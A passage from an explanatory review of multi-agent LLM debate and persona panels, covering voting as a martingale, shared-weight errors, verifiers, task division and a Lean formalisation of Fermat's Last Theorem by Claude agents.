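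Suppose five members all start with those counts. On average, three of the five first answers are right, so each member moves from 3 counts out of 5 to 6 out of 10, which is still 60 per cent. If four answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are right it falls to 50. These movements balance out. In general, if a member has *a* counts out of *A* for the right answer, so that p = a/A, and it reads N answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is

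(a + Np) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. It goes up and down, but the expected profit is zero after any number of rounds.

In this example, discussion makes the vote slightly worse. A majority of the five first answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one exchange, each member is still right 60 per cent of the time, but a majority is right only 66.7 per cent, because chance in the first-round answers has shifted all five beliefs in the same direction.

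In experiments by Choi and colleagues, voting without debate was more accurate on average than debating. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9 per cent over seven tests when they voted on their first answers, 73.8 after two rounds of debate and 70.5 after five. The researchers tried personas on two of the tests. On school mathematics, a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7 per cent by voting without debate, 80.3 after two rounds and 74.3 after five. On medical questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist improved from 82.4 to 84.2 per cent after two rounds of debate, a gain of five questions out of 272.

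### Where the argument fails

The model assumes that each member counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, and that the average belief among the members it reads equals its own. The second assumption is true if all members start alike and read one another.

Real debates can do worse than the model predicts. Choi and colleagues describe members' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, but on formal logic Qwen's fell from 49.4 per cent in the first round to 40.5 in the fifth. Their round-by-round figures also seem to start after the first exchange, since a lone copy scored 81.4 per cent on arithmetic and the figures begin at 54.0. If so, they leave out the largest drop. Members evidently abandon right answers more readily than they would if they counted everyone's answers fairly, although some of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format. Incentives don't seem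 to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they gave one up after reading other models' answers.

Personas break the second assumption, because they may start with different beliefs. If they all read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the panel's average belief still stays level. But suppose a specialist has 8 counts out of 10 for the right answer and a generalist has 1 out of 2, so their average belief in it is 65 per cent. After each reads both answers, the specialist's expected belief falls to 77.5 per cent and the generalist's rises to 57.5, which raises the average to 67.5. The average rises because the more reliable member holds its belief more firmly. If the less reliable member did, the average would fall.

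Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, build on this kind of asymmetry. They prove that expected belief in the correct answer rises if confident answers are more often right and members give them more weight. They also trained two small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other members' ratings. On formal logic, the trained Qwen panel scored 61.9 per cent, compared with 54.8 for a vote and 57.1 for ordinary debate. Across all academic subjects, it led the vote by only 76.9 to 76.4. The trained panel also chose its starting answers from ten candidates instead of five, so discussion does not account for all of the gain. Confidence is also a poor guide to mistakes that come from the shared weights, because every member of the panel that named France would have been confident.

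### Three copies, twelve rounds

A member in a debate gets extra attempts at the question as well as other members' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. They ran three copies of one model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B), without personas, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety, 1,700 of which had a reference answer. In a control condition, each copy revised its answer for the same number of rounds but saw only its own previous response.

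On 600 of the questions, the debate ran for twelve rounds. Where the first answers had disagreed, the three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes by the end, depending on the model, while copies that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Selecting questions with early disagreement makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. Across all questions with a reference answer, the figure after three rounds was 1.07 for each debating panel and 1.27 to 1.62 for copies working alone. Most of the drop from three votes therefore occurred without discussion, and discussion brought the panels close to a single vote.

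A low effective number of votes isn't necessarily a bad result, because members who pooled what they knew and nearly always agreed on the correct answer would also be worth about one vote. The accuracy figures show whether that happened. The table covers results after three rounds of discussion, on multiple-choice questions where every answer was readable.

| Model | First vote right | Right after debate | Unanimous and wrong, working alone | Unanimous and wrong, debating |
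|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 89.2% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% |

On Gemma, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, and unanimous wrong answers were 3.6 points more common in debate than among copies working alone. The 0.5-point gain on Llama could be due to chance. Even the larger gains overstate the benefit of debate, because the debaters wrote twelve answers in all and the first vote used three. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate ties with or loses to a vote over an equal number of samples. However, *PACE* (2026), which gathers results from earlier experiments, includes one in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points on a set of hard academic questions, with comparable compute. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which also had a control without communication, found that members who corrected themselves alone did at least as well as debaters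 on hard questions with all three of its models.

After debate, Qwen's panel was wrong on 10.8 per cent of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8 per cent, so about nine in ten of its errors came without dissent. For Llama's panel, the share was more than eight in ten. When the first majority was wrong, each panel ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time. When the copies worked alone, this happened 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

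When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the panel settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, so the lone dissenter won fairly often. On Qwen and Gemma, the majority had prevailed about as often in panels that ended up right as in those that ended up wrong, so the dissenter's success had little to do with being right. Llama was the only model where overturning the majority favoured the correct answer.

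To see when members change their minds, Batra and colleagues also interrupted members that were about to change their answer, before they had written any reasoning, and made them choose an answer. Qwen's forced choice matched its eventual new answer 65.4 per cent of the time in debate and 22.3 per cent of the time when it worked alone. The explanation in the transcript therefore often came after the decision. The arguments still mattered, because another member's reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as that member's answer alone.

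Job titles affected the models less than track records did. If Qwen were evenly split between two answers, describing the writer of a message as a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public would shift it to about 52 to 48. A good track record instead of a poor one would shift it to about 64 to 36. Titles affected Gemma much more than Qwen, but still less than records did. Personas that share weights can differ in title without differing much in reliability, so a model that defers to titles may follow the wrong persona.

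The experiments used small models and a single style of debate, and the copies had no roles. Personas might start with more varied mistakes, and larger models might resist bad arguments better, so the exact figures may not apply to either.

### Reviewers with different temperaments

Members can take different roles instead of debating as equals, as in *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One member, the author, writes an answer, and several reviewers assess it without seeing one another's comments. A meta-reviewer then combines the reviews and either accepts the answer or sends it back with suggestions. In one example, a small dog in the problem weighs 10 pounds. The author correctly works out that a mastiff weighs 22 times as much, but then sets the mastiff's weight to 10 pounds and gets the small dog's weight wrong. One reviewer points out that this contradicts the problem, and the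 author corrects the answer to 220 pounds.

Wang and colleagues tested whether reviewers work better when given personas, such as a conservative and an aggressive one. Across five models and three sets of questions, personas lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons, raised it in 3 and made no difference in 1, for an average loss of about 1.1 percentage points. All three gains were on general academic questions, and the losses were largest on graduate-level science. Each score comes from three runs of 100 questions, so most of the individual differences could be chance, but the results give no reason to expect a benefit.

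The researchers suggest two reasons. Random sampling already made the reviews vary, so the personas added little variety. Aggressive reviewers also found fault with correct answers, which sometimes led the meta-reviewer to have those answers changed.

A reviewer with different weights may be more useful, though the evidence is mixed. The system scored 44.0 per cent on the science questions with the model Mixtral 8x22b in every role, and adding personas reduced the score to 40.0. It scored 46.4 when GPT-3.5, a weaker model, served as both the reviewers and the meta-reviewer, but 41.7 when GPT-3.5 served only as the reviewers. These differences are small for a test of this size. Ferreira and colleagues found a larger difference in debates, where teams of different models overturned 64 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 per cent for copies of one model.

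### When discussion has the most to offer

Discussion should help most when members have different information. Suppose three members choose between two job candidates, A and B. All three know of the same two strengths of B, and each knows of one different strength of A. Each member would therefore vote for B. Together they know of three strengths of A, but they can discover that A is better only by sharing what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

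People often fail to make that exchange. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies found that groups talk more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. Language models have the same difficulty. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a test of 15 models in which groups with divided information were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time. *Consilience* (2026) reports that larger or generally stronger models were not reliably better at pooling what they knew.

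Personas normally receive the same documents, so they have no hidden profile to solve. A developer could give each persona a different document, but the test suggests that putting all the documents in one prompt works better. Dividing the documents makes sense mainly when they are too long for one prompt or must be kept separate for confidentiality.

Discussion can also help if members are better at recognising a mistake than at avoiding it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this possibility to the counting model by letting each member judge what it reads. In the example with five members, suppose each also adds one count for the answer that its own check supports. If the check is right 80 per cent of the time, expected belief in the correct answer rises from 60 per cent to 61.8. If the check is right only 60 per cent of the time, as often as the members' answers are, expected belief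 stays the same. If it is right half the time, belief falls to 59.1 per cent.

Arithmetic slips and contradictions, such as the one about the mastiff, are often easier to spot in an answer than to avoid when writing one. This isn't true of a false belief stored in the weights, because the persona checking the answer shares that belief.

### What agreement is worth afterwards

If three members are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, their unanimous answers are right 98.5 per cent of the time. After a long discussion, the three votes provide about as much information as one, so a unanimous answer is hardly more likely to be right than the panel's answers in general. Qwen's panel agreed on 99.3 per cent of all 600 questions after twelve rounds of debate, and on 83.6 per cent when its members worked alone. If those rates also hold for the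 questions with a reference answer, about 14 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong after debate, compared with about 11 per cent without it. The members who worked alone also disagreed on about one question in six, and a person could then have checked those questions.

Votes cast before the discussion are therefore better evidence than those cast after it, and a scaffold can easily save them. An answer has more support if all three members of a panel chose it at the start than if they began split two to one and then agreed, though members with the same weights may share a mistake from the start. A scaffold can also collect a private answer in every round, as *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) does, to record a member's doubts even if its public answer follows the group.

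A discussion may still produce a reason that someone can check. The reviewer's objection about the mastiff is correct no matter how many members accept it, and anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 10 by 22.

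## Whether a panel can do better than the model it runs on

A persona panel may be able to do better than its model if the scaffold does more than collect votes. The scaffold can also test answers, split a task into easier steps, or give the members something new to read. Calculations like the one that settles the mastiff's weight are one reason to doubt the common argument that a panel can never do better, though that argument is largely right about voting.

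### The argument for a ceiling

The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Every persona's answer comes from the same weights.
- A vote returns the answer that the personas mostly give.
- Therefore, a persona panel cannot correct what the weights have wrong.

The personas' answers depend on the prompt as well as the weights they share. If the prompt contains a search result or a calculator's output, an answer can include information that the weights lack. The same weights can also produce different answers to the same question, so a model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 is still right one time in 20.

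The premise about voting holds for a large majority vote, which selects the most common answer, but not for a scaffold that tests every answer and keeps one that passes, since that answer may have come from only one persona.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a model can be wrong in several ways. It may never give the right answer, whatever the prompt. It may give the right answer, but less often than some wrong one. Or it may fail at a long task even though it can do each step. A vote on final answers is likely to fail in all three cases. In the second and third, however, the model can still produce correct answers or steps for a scaffold to select, and in the first, a document may supply what is missing.

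### The most that choosing can achieve

Many scaffolds end by picking one member's answer. Chen states that the accuracy of any such scaffold cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate. If every member is wrong about a question, any answer chosen from theirs is wrong too. This limit applies to all kinds of votes. It also applies to routers, which send each question to the member most likely to get it right, and a perfect router would reach it.

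It follows that the largest possible gain over the best member is

gain = share of questions the best member gets wrong − co-failure rate

If the best persona is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and all the personas are wrong on the same 12 per cent, no method of choosing among their answers can improve on the best persona's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

The limit doesn't apply to a scaffold that writes a new answer. An average of two guesses can be closer to the truth than either guess, and an aggregator can combine the correct parts of two answers. In a debate, the limit depends on the members' final answers, not their first ones.

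The co-failure rate is easy to overestimate. Chen's finding in June 2026 that 67 models had all failed the same 17 competition mathematics problems was wrong. An audit in September traced 16 of the 17 failures to grading defects and the other to a truncated answer, according to Chen's corrected account, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). Some reference answers, such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match.

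The corrected rate is 0 in 330, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be up to about 1 per cent. The best model's score rose from 83.6 to 98.8 per cent, which leaves only 1.2 points for any router or vote to gain. After the correction, these problems also no longer provide evidence that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict.

Other tests gave similar results after the audit. At least one model solved each competition programming problem once the grading program accepted all valid outputs. At least one model also correctly answered each of 54 science questions without seeing the options, although under the strictest marking rule all the models missed the same four. On a general academic test, all the models missed the same one question out of 124, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

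A single model can also have a low co-failure rate if it makes enough attempts. According to an analysis by the AIMO 3 organisers that Nitarach cites, a hundred attempts by gpt-oss-120b would include at least one correct answer on about 49 of the 50 problems. Votes among eight attempts solved only about 39.

### Having the right answer and finding it

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Every model received the same prompt to act as an expert in Colombian law, and none had internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5 per cent. A majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

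Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answer but that voting cannot recover it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If the average includes questions that only one model missed, this figure overstates the agreement, since a single model always agrees with itself. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, as well as the average model score of about 75 per cent. It lost to Gemini because weaker models that shared a mistake could outvote Gemini.

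The coverage figure is much less impressive than it looks. If n members guess at random among k options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ:

| Members guessing | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 99.997% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
| 31 | almost 100% | 99.99% | 96.2% |

Fifteen people who knew no law and guessed at random would reach 98.7 per cent coverage on this test, slightly more than the models did. With two options, 31 random guesses would all be wrong on only about one question in two billion. High coverage on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that any member knew the answer.

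The models were not guessing on most questions, but some of their coverage probably came from luck. On 22 questions, only one to three of the 15 models were right, whereas 15 models guessing at random would average 3.75 correct answers per question. If all 22 were lucky, the models' coverage without luck was only about 91 per cent, barely more than Gemini's alone. Some of those answers surely came from knowledge, so the true figure lies between 91 per cent and the measured coverage. Coverage is more informative on tasks such as open-ended mathematics and programming, where a guess is very unlikely to be right.

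All 15 models missed the same five questions, and each of the five has a possible explanation other than ignorance of the law. In two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Another depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of doctrine.

Even when some member can answer a question correctly, a router has to pick that member. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models. The simplest scored 90.6 per cent, against 90.1 for the best single model, and a router built on GPT-5-mini sent every question to the same model. These results predate the audit, and some of the questions came from the set with faulty grading. *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (2026) reports more success with JiSi, which combines open models by routing and aggregation. JiSi outscored every individual model in the comparison.

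### Testing the answers

Suppose a scaffold prompts twenty personas for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Nineteen answer that there are none because 8,051 is prime, and one answers 83 and 97. A majority vote returns the wrong answer, but a program that multiplies each proposed pair confirms that 83 × 97 is 8,051 and returns the right one, even though only one persona proposed it.

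The multiplication is a verifier, a check that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. With a verifier, extra attempts are useful even if the model is usually wrong. If the model is right 5 per cent of the time, at least one of 20 samples is right 64 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 is right 99.4 per cent of the time.

A verifier can also select the right answer over a very common mistake if at least one sample is right. In the mathematics tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, a model's most frequent answer was wrong on 4 to 26 per cent of the problems in one set. On those problems, the most common mistake made up 65 to 87 per cent of wrong responses, depending on the model.

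A verifier that accepts some wrong answers is much less useful when right ones are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. If the verifier accepted only 1 per cent of wrong answers, 84 per cent of the accepted answers would be right.

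Verifiers can also reject right answers, as Chen's grading program did when the reference answer was "x=5". Test suites for code can have similar faults, and OpenAI has audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, to look for them.

Some checks cover only part of an answer. When the models in the Colombian study wrote out their legal reasoning, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct. A program could look up every citation and reject those that don't exist, but it would not detect a real law applied to the wrong situation.

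### When the checker runs on the same weights

Many answers can't be checked with a test like multiplication, so developers often ask another persona to check them. Suppose a writer persona answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the mistakes are slips, and ten come from false beliefs stored in the weights. A checker misses one slip in five, but it accepts every answer based on a false belief because it holds the same belief. The table compares the average number of wrong answers left after each check with the number left by checkers that make independent errors and miss one in five mistakes of either kind.

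| Number of checkers | Independent errors | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 10.08 |

The first checker is useful in both cases, since it removes 8 mistakes even when it shares the writer's beliefs. Adding more checkers with the same weights adds almost no benefit. A checker with different weights may accept some of the same false claims, but it may also reject a few that the writer's model would accept.

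Shared beliefs can also lead a checker to reject correct answers. If one persona finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a judge that believes 8,051 is prime may discard the answer, which is worse than having no checker. The judge would probably accept the answer if the prompt told it to multiply 83 by 97 instead of giving an opinion. A persona can therefore be a fairly good verifier when the check consists of steps the model performs reliably, but a poor one when it relies on the model's beliefs.

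### Dividing the task

A scaffold can also give the model smaller pieces of work. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. It completes the whole calculation correctly in 36 per cent of attempts. If the scaffold instead samples each step five times, takes a majority vote, and passes the result to the next step, each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole calculation 97.7 per cent.

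With 20 steps, a vote on the final results might also work if the wrong ones were all different. With 200 steps, a complete attempt would be right only about once in 28,500 tries, so a vote on the final results would almost never include a right one. Voting at each step would still produce the right result 79 per cent of the time. Both methods use the same weights, so the failure at 200 steps is a limit of voting on whole answers, not of what a scaffold can get from the model.

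The example assumes that the model's mistakes are random slips. Suppose instead that it always gets 19 of the 20 steps right and always gets the other one wrong. It is still right on 95 per cent of steps, but voting at each step would never complete the calculation. Dividing the task into steps helps only if the model can do every necessary step, or if the scaffold can find a route around the step the model can't do.

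The roles in a divided task are jobs, such as planning or testing, and personalities matter less. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that worked on a shared codebase. (An agent is a model that a scaffold lets act repeatedly, for example by editing files and running programs.) Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel on three types of processor. No single answer from a model could be that long. Carlini didn't compare the team with one agent working for as many sessions, so the project doesn't show how much of the result came from using a team rather than from the amount of working time.

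Dividing a task also has drawbacks, because members have to pass on everything the others need. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would perform better.

### Giving the members different evidence

Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian study were about Resolution 368 of 2014, which the prompt did not include. All 15 models got one of them wrong, and 14 got the other wrong. A third question was about a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data.

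Suppose a scaffold gives the resolution to one member, which reads it and answers correctly. In a majority vote, the other 14 would outvote it. To prevent this, the scaffold has to give more weight to the member that read the resolution or share the resolution with everyone, in which case one member would probably have been enough.

A panel can do better than the model it runs on when its members consult different sources. Suppose three personas each consult a separate source that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the sources' errors are independent. A majority of the three is then right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all consult the same source, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem fits the case with separate sources. The gain shrinks if the sources copied one another, if the personas run the same search and get the same pages, or if they all misread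 what they find.

Several members can also read more than fits into one prompt. According to AI Frontier Lectures' *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperform Single Agents*, a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test of broad research questions. Each copy searched separately and passed a summary to the lead agent. The models date from 2025, and the result doesn't separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of reading more. It is still evidence that a team can do better than its strongest member, even when the others are weaker.

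### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The agents divided the work and used a strict verifier to check it. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents rewrote a version of his argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

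According to Anthropic, dozens of agents running on one internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens in 11 days. The agents therefore seem to have shared weights, as personas on one model do, although their roles were to prove and review statements rather than play characters.

People contributed a good deal before the run but little during it. Wiles and other mathematicians had worked out the argument, and Lean users had written Mathlib, the library of proofs that the agents built on. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. During the run, people sometimes commented on priorities, asking, for example, for one theorem "to be done soon". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the people involved in the run wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the single line that states the theorem.

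The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform by a group that includes members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of which mathematical statements depend on which others. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the statements it depended on, while other agents worked on those. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines. This was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a better scaffold can let agents finish a project they had failed at before, without a new model.

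The agents, which shared weights, also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, however, a reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued that a case worked instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample.

The same type of mistake also appeared twice that day. It resembles concluding that two numbers are equal because their squares are equal, which fails for 3 and −3. In one case, an agent noticed the mistake in its own work. In the other, an agent had approved a lemma because of it and noticed only after another agent objected. People make this mistake too, but one would expect it to recur among agents with the same weights. If every reviewer had made it, they would have approved the lemma.

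Lean doesn't have this weakness, because it checks proofs by fixed rules of logic, regardless of what the agents believe. A false lemma that passes review can waste the agents' time, but they cannot complete a valid Lean proof of it. Because Prove2Me tested each proof separately before labeling it "Proved", the researchers also recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one project. The build was set up to fail if any step was missing or if the theorem relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two other programs then checked the result, one of them an independent version of the part of Lean that checks proofs.

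Lean also cannot check whether a statement means what people intend, so a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass. For this reason, people wrote the final statement, and one of the checking programs compared it with a reference version. The intermediate statements needed less protection, since a badly chosen one could not lead to a false final theorem.

The result goes beyond what the model could do in one answer, and voting among complete attempts could not have produced it. But the scaffold still depended on the model's abilities, because some agent had to prove each necessary step. When one method stalled, an agent could sometimes find another, as when it replaced a geometric argument about part of Mazur's theorem with an algebraic one. Dividing the work also led to a lot of duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for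 word.

Few tasks have a verifier as reliable as Lean. A panel that gives medical or legal advice can divide its work in the same way, but it can't test every step, so a mistake that all its members share may remain in the final advice.

### Several voices in one chain of thought

A panel may not need separate personas. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and parts of it can read like a conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models do better partly because they simulate several speakers with different personalities and expertise. For instance, while working on a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene."

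Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary versions built from the same base models on 8,262 problems. Another model labelled conversational features in each chain of thought. After controlling for length, the researchers found that the share of chains containing self-posed questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and the share containing changes of perspective was 21 points higher.

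These differences don't show that the voices cause better answers. The training that made the reasoning models more accurate may have produced the conversational style as a side effect. The voices are also more common on harder problems, so their effect is hard to judge from ordinary answers.

Two of the experiments provide better evidence. In one, the researchers took a model with 8 billion weights and strengthened a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation. The model became more accurate, and a wider range of patterns linked to personality and expertise became active. In the other, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues, then rewarded them for correct answers. The models that started with dialogues improved faster, especially early on. Models given neither kind of initial training also began to question themselves when the researchers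 rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting.

Both experiments show that changing a model's style of reasoning can change how well it performs, but they don't establish that separate voices cause the improvement. An expression of surprise often comes before a model checks its work or goes back to try another approach, and Kim and colleagues find that part of the gain comes through such strategies. The dialogues may also have contained more checking than the monologues. To isolate the effect of the voices, an experiment would have to keep the amount of checking the same and vary only whether the checking takes the form of a conversation.

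Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, found weaker support. They identified patterns of internal activity for eight roles in problem-solving, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and tracked them in four open models. The patterns helped predict whether an answer would be right, but not clearly more than randomly chosen patterns did. The eight patterns also overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent ones.

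Herrmann and colleagues then strengthened or weakened particular roles at particular points in the reasoning. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points on three models but fell from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent on Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers do not claim that the models contain distinct voices.

*DialogueReason* (2025) trains a model to reason as a dialogue between explicit characters. This may make the reasoning easier to follow, but the characters still share one set of weights and so have no separate knowledge.

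If a reasoning model already raises and answers objections before it replies, an outside sceptic may only repeat that work.
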